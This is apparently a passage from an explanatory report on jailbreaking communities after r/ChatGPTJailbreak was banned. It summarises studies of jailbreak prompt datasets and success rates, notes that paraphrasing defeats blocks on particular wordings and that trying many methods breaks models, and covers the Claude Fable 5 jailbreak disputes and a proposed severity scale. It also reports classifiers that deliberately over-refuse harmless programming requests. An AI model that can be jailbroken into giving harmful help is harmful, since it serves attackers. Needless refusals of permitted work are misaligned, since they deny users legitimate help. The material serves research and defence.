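PiunikaWeb reported on the day of the ban that displaced users were filling Discord servers, and that some were moving their prompts to decentralized platforms, which no single company controls. Jailbreaking groups already existed on Discord. BreakGPT, one of the Discord groups from which Shen and colleagues had collected prompts in April 2023, also appears on Pillar Security's list of recommended communities.

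Someone also set up a replacement under the old name, registering its web domain on December 20, two days after the reported ban. URLert, a service that assesses websites for security risks, describes the site as a community for sharing jailbreaks of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The site runs on Lemmy, free software for Reddit-style forums that anyone can host. It lists its operator only as the "ChatGPTJailbreak Community", so it is unclear whether the former moderators run it. URLert rates its traffic as low and ranks it at about 1.8 million among websites, so most of the old forum's 229,000 members evidently did not move there or do not visit often.

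There seem to be no news reports from 2026 of Reddit restoring the forum. It is unclear whether a new subreddit has replaced it, or how active the Lemmy site remains late in the year.

### Does a ban only hide the activity?

RoboRhythms argues that the ban will only push jailbreaking out of sight, not reduce it. Earlier bans offer a partial test of this claim. In the summer of 2015, Reddit closed r/fatpeoplehate, which ridiculed overweight people, and r/CoonTown, a racist forum with more than 20,000 subscribers. Chandrasekharan and colleagues examined what happened afterward.

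The researchers identified 22,211 regular posters from the first forum and 3,347 from the second. They matched each one with a user who had not posted in the banned forum but had posted in similar subreddits, and whose account was similar in age, popularity and activity. This comparison group mattered because activity on Reddit was falling that summer for unrelated reasons. To measure hate speech, the researchers used a program to find words that were unusually common in the two forums, then selected by hand the ones people used mainly to express hatred.

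After the ban, 21% of r/fatpeoplehate posters stopped posting on Reddit, compared with 10% of matched users. For r/CoonTown the gap was smaller, 19% against 16%, but more of its posters deleted their accounts (21% against 13%). Those who stayed posted about as much as the matched users, but their use of the hand-selected hate words fell relative to those users, by 91% for r/fatpeoplehate and 81% for r/CoonTown. Measured with the longer, unedited word list, the fall for r/CoonTown was only 59%. Hate speech did not rise significantly in the other subreddits these users moved to.

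The bans dispersed the users and reduced the behavior on Reddit. But many users regrouped on Voat, a rival site, where Chandrasekharan and colleagues found 1,536 usernames that exactly matched those of r/fatpeoplehate users. The researchers concluded that Reddit had made these people "someone else's problem" and had probably not made the internet as a whole less hateful.

That result applies only partly to jailbreaking. Hateful comments do much of their harm where people read them, so removing them from Reddit helps Reddit's users. A jailbreak works equally well in a chatbot whether the user copied it from Reddit or from Discord. Fewer jailbreaks on Reddit would therefore mean fewer jailbroken conversations only among people who would never have looked beyond Reddit. There may be many such people, because a casual user can easily come across a forum with 229,000 members, while a Discord group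 usually requires an invitation.

The conditions that helped in 2015 may also be missing. Chandrasekharan and colleagues suggest the bans worked partly because Reddit closed copycat forums before they could grow and moderators elsewhere did not tolerate the newcomers' behavior. In 2023, by contrast, r/ChatGPT and r/ChatGPTPromptGenius had labels that members could attach to jailbreak posts. If their moderators still accept such posts, displaced members can continue there openly.

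Even for hate speech, the evidence is more limited than one striking result suggests. *When the Echo Chamber Shatters* (Trujillo, Rosenblatt and colleagues, 2021) notes that most earlier studies examined only one or two subreddits, often picked because they were notorious, and describes the overall findings on community bans as mixed. No one appears to have run a similar before-and-after comparison for r/ChatGPTJailbreak.

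Jailbreaking was still partly visible to outsiders after the ban. The Lemmy site is on the open web, and Shen and colleagues found their six Discord groups by searching a public directory. But outsiders lost a single large archive where they could read three years of prompts and comments without asking for access.

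## How do AI companies and safety researchers regard jailbreakers?

Safety researchers regarded r/ChatGPTJailbreak mainly as a source of data. AI companies have had more mixed views of jailbreakers, because a public prompt that reveals a weakness to the company also helps anyone who wants to exploit that weakness.

### Jailbreak prompts as data

Shen and colleagues later extended their collection to December 2023, bringing it to 1,405 jailbreak prompts. Of these, 509 came from three prompt-sharing websites, 469 from six Discord groups, 425 from three subreddits and two from an existing dataset. r/ChatGPTJailbreak contributed 225, more than any other source except the website FlowGPT, which had 405.

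Many of these prompts were rewrites of one another. The researchers counted the single-character edits needed to turn each prompt into every other, then used a program to group those that were similar enough. This produced 131 clusters of prompts, which they call "communities". About nine in ten clusters had fewer than nine prompts. The original DAN and its close variants formed one of the few large ones. Most contributors were amateurs, and 632 of the 803 accounts that shared a jailbreak did so only once.

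Large clusters of prompts usually appeared first on Reddit or Discord and reached the websites an average of 23 days later, so a company watching the forums could have had about three weeks' notice before a prompt spread further. One cluster took 142 days to get from Discord to Reddit, apparently because its creators had asked others not to post it publicly. Watching the forums would have helped less by the end of the study, because from September 2023 about three-quarters or more of new prompts came from websites.

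Shen and colleagues tested 55 of the jailbreak prompts on six models, using 390 questions on subjects that OpenAI's rules then restricted. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, answered 41% of the questions without a jailbreak. With a jailbreak, it answered 69% on average, and with the best prompt it answered almost all of them. For questions about illegal activity, the rate rose from 5% to 52%. For political lobbying, it fell from 97% to 90%, mainly because some badly designed jailbreaks caused refusals.

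In November 2023 OpenAI released a version of GPT-3.5 on which the average success rate fell to 10%. This version refused even to add one and one when the old prompts were attached, so OpenAI had probably found a way to recognize the prompts themselves. Paraphrasing the prompts undid much of the improvement, raising the best one's success rate from 48% to as much as 86%. This is good evidence that OpenAI was blocking particular wordings, as DAN's creators had suspected. GPT-3.5 is long out of date, so these percentages can't be applied to current models.

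### How much does a successful jailbreak yield?

A jailbroken model's answer may still be useless. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce a technique that Yong and colleagues had credited with a 43% success rate against GPT-4, and got mostly vacuous or incoherent answers. Many earlier researchers had counted a jailbreak as successful whenever the model did not openly refuse, which made jailbreaks look more dangerous than they were.

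Souly and colleagues therefore scored answers from 0 to 1 by how useful they would be to an attacker. A refusal got zero, and any other answer got the average of its ratings for how specific and how convincing it was. They tried 37 jailbreak methods on three models with 313 questions. Only two methods averaged more than 0.5 on GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's best models.

The researchers suspected that jailbreaks make a model less capable as well as more compliant. They tried the same jailbreaks on Dolphin, a model trained not to refuse, so that any difference in its scores had to come from the quality of its answers. They also added the jailbreaks to harmless exam questions and gave them to GPT-4o. In both experiments, the jailbreaks that best overcame refusals tended to produce worse answers. A user who posts a screenshot of a chatbot agreeing to something terrible may therefore have gotten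 little useful information from it.

Most of the individual jailbreaks were weak, but an attacker can try more than one. When Souly and colleagues took the best of the 37 for each question, the average score was between 0.95 and 0.99, depending on the model. So the models were easy to break for someone patient enough to try many jailbreaks.

Jailbreakers do not appear to be getting more sophisticated, according to *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025), a study of 2.2 million chatbot conversations. Jailbreaks differed very little from ordinary conversations on measures such as vocabulary, predictability and readability. Users' messages did not become noticeably more complex over time, while chatbots' replies became less toxic in June 2023 and mostly stayed that way. Creo and colleagues conclude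 that there is a practical limit to how complex ordinary users' jailbreaks get. They worry more that academics will publish sophisticated attacks for other people to copy.

Their definition of a jailbreak makes this conclusion doubtful. They counted a conversation as a successful jailbreak if a program rated both the user's messages and the chatbot's replies as toxic. A user and a chatbot swearing at each other would count, but a polite request for weapons instructions would not. In the tests by Shen and colleagues, only 0.01% of the replies to prompts from the original DAN cluster were toxic, so the method would miss nearly all of them. Shen and colleagues also found that the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 was about as easy to jailbreak as the March version, so the cleaner language that Creo and colleagues found in June may have had little to do with jailbreaking.

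The two studies also had different results on length. In one, published jailbreaks were about one and a half times as long as ordinary published prompts and grew longer during 2023. In the other, the conversations that Creo and colleagues labeled as jailbreaks were only slightly longer than the rest. Their "specialized" users were visitors to the DEF CON hacker conference and people who shared chats on the site ShareGPT, not regulars of a jailbreaking forum, so their study is better evidence about rude conversations than about the people who wrote DAN.

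### From user control to account bans

In March 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, spoke of jailbreakers with some sympathy. He told the podcaster Lex Fridman that he had worked on jailbreaking an iPhone when he was young, and that it was "very strange to be on the other side", as Pero reports. Altman thought people jailbroke ChatGPT because OpenAI had not yet worked out how to give them enough control within "very broad bounds", and he expected less need for jailbreaking once it had. He also told Fridman that the creativity of the world would beat any team of testers OpenAI could hire.

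That may be true of users who want darker fiction, but OpenAI has no intention of satisfying someone who wants ransomware.

OpenAI takes a stricter tone in its present usage policies, warning that circumventing its safeguards "may mean you lose access to our systems or experience other penalties", though users can appeal. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* describes automated systems that look for violations, including blocklists, reasoning models and safety classifiers (separate AI systems that check a chatbot's inputs or outputs). It is unclear how often OpenAI closes an account for jailbreaking alone.

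Companies have reason to treat some jailbreakers as a threat. Mascellino (2026), in *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform*, reports that a Russian-speaking hacker called Trim built a commercial tool, based on jailbroken versions of Anthropic's Claude, for attacking computer systems.

A company could also hire jailbreakers. People often say that Alex Albert went from running Jailbreak Chat to a job at Anthropic, but The Cognitive Revolution's interview *Why "Jailbreaking" ChatGPT is a public service* introduces him only as the site's creator, so it doesn't confirm the move.

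### Pliny's claim about Claude Fable 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of one model. It gave Claude Mythos 5, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, to a few trusted partners, and released Claude Fable 5 to the public with much stronger safeguards. When Fable 5's classifiers detect a risky request about cybersecurity or biology, an older, weaker model answers instead.

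Soon after the release, Pliny the Liberator announced on X that Fable 5 was "liberated". According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Pliny posted screenshots of answers on subjects including explosives and cybersecurity, along with what Pliny said were the model's internal instructions.

Anthropic replied that this was not a jailbreak of its safety systems. It said that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general, publicly available information. The company argued that Pliny had got the model to continue after it refused but had not disabled the classifiers, which work separately from the model.

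The disagreement is partly about what counts as a jailbreak. Jailbreakers usually count any answer the model would otherwise have refused to give, and by that standard Pliny may well have succeeded. Anthropic counted only serious help with something dangerous. It was also judging its own product, and outsiders could not check which model had produced each answer. But a screenshot of a model discussing a forbidden subject is weak evidence of danger, for the reasons Souly and colleagues found. The leaked instructions matter even less, since Anthropic publishes such instructions itself.

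### Amazon's finding and the export controls

In a separate case with much larger consequences, researchers at Amazon got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"* reports that Amazon apparently told Anthropic first, and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also discussed the issue with US officials.

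On June 12 the US government barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic objected that a narrow potential jailbreak was no reason to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It said that applying the same standard to every developer would essentially halt new releases.

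Anthropic's argument depends on what attackers could already do without the jailbreak. It tested other models on the same tasks and found that several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, even its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code. If so, the jailbreak did not give attackers any new capability.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but it had some outside support. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read the Amazon report, which Anthropic had given her, and said the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The government's letter did not explain its concern in detail, so it is hard to tell whether officials disputed the comparison with other models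 or thought it irrelevant.

The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The classifier also blocked harmless requests more often during routine programming.

Those mistaken refusals are partly deliberate. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones get through, and it made this safety margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Jailbreakers are therefore right that many refusals are needless, but a person who gets past one may only have obtained an answer that was probably harmless. Anthropic considers such jailbreaks minor, and it includes the Fable 5 jailbreaks reported by the end of June among them. It considers a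 universal jailbreak, which would unlock a whole class of harmful behavior, far more serious, and said that nobody had yet found one for Fable 5.

### Why a rude joke and a cyberattack differ

The episode showed that companies and governments had no agreed way to rate how serious a jailbreak was. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic would work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scoring system. In a draft published after Fable 5's return, Anthropic proposed using four factors to score cybersecurity jailbreaks on a scale from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is several times more serious than the one below.

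| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools can do the same | The output greatly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | Works on one narrow target | Works on many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | Needs skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Takes specialist work to find, or stays confidential | Already public |

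Anthropic scores capability gain first, and if it is zero, the scoring stops at CJS-0. Otherwise, Anthropic adds up the four scores to get a provisional level, which reviewers may raise but not lower.

Under that rule, a prompt like DAN that produced only insults would rate CJS-0, even if it worked on any question, needed no skill and was all over Reddit. It would score high on the last three axes but give an attacker no new ability. A jailbreak that helped experts break into many kinds of system could rate far higher, even if it took weeks to find. If Anthropic's tests were right, Amazon's finding would also belong at or near the bottom of the scale.

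The scale compares a jailbreak with the tools available at the time, so the same output can change level. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbreak had led a model to discover the flaw then, attackers would have gained something valuable. Today every scanner detects it, so the capability gain is zero. A drawback is that a careless competitor can lower the scores for jailbreaks of other companies' models by releasing an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, even though the possible damage stays the same.

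The scale is also limited to cyberattacks, so it can't measure the harm from much of what people on Reddit did with jailbreaks, such as altering photographs of women without their consent.

The severity score includes discoverability, which gives jailbreakers a reason to report privately. A technique that a trusted person keeps confidential scores zero for discoverability and one that is already public gets the full score, so publishing a prompt can raise the severity score of the weakness it exploits. Anthropic has opened a program on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit possible Fable 5 jailbreaks. Its two posts about the program do not mention payment.

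Private reporting also depends on the company replying. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a report from December 5, cites a security researcher who says that Anthropic does not reply to emails about its mistakes and that a jailbreak still works. In July, the researcher and collaborators from the Software Engineering Institute's CERT division had described several ways around Claude's protections. This is one person's account, but a researcher who gets no reply has less reason to keep the next discovery private.
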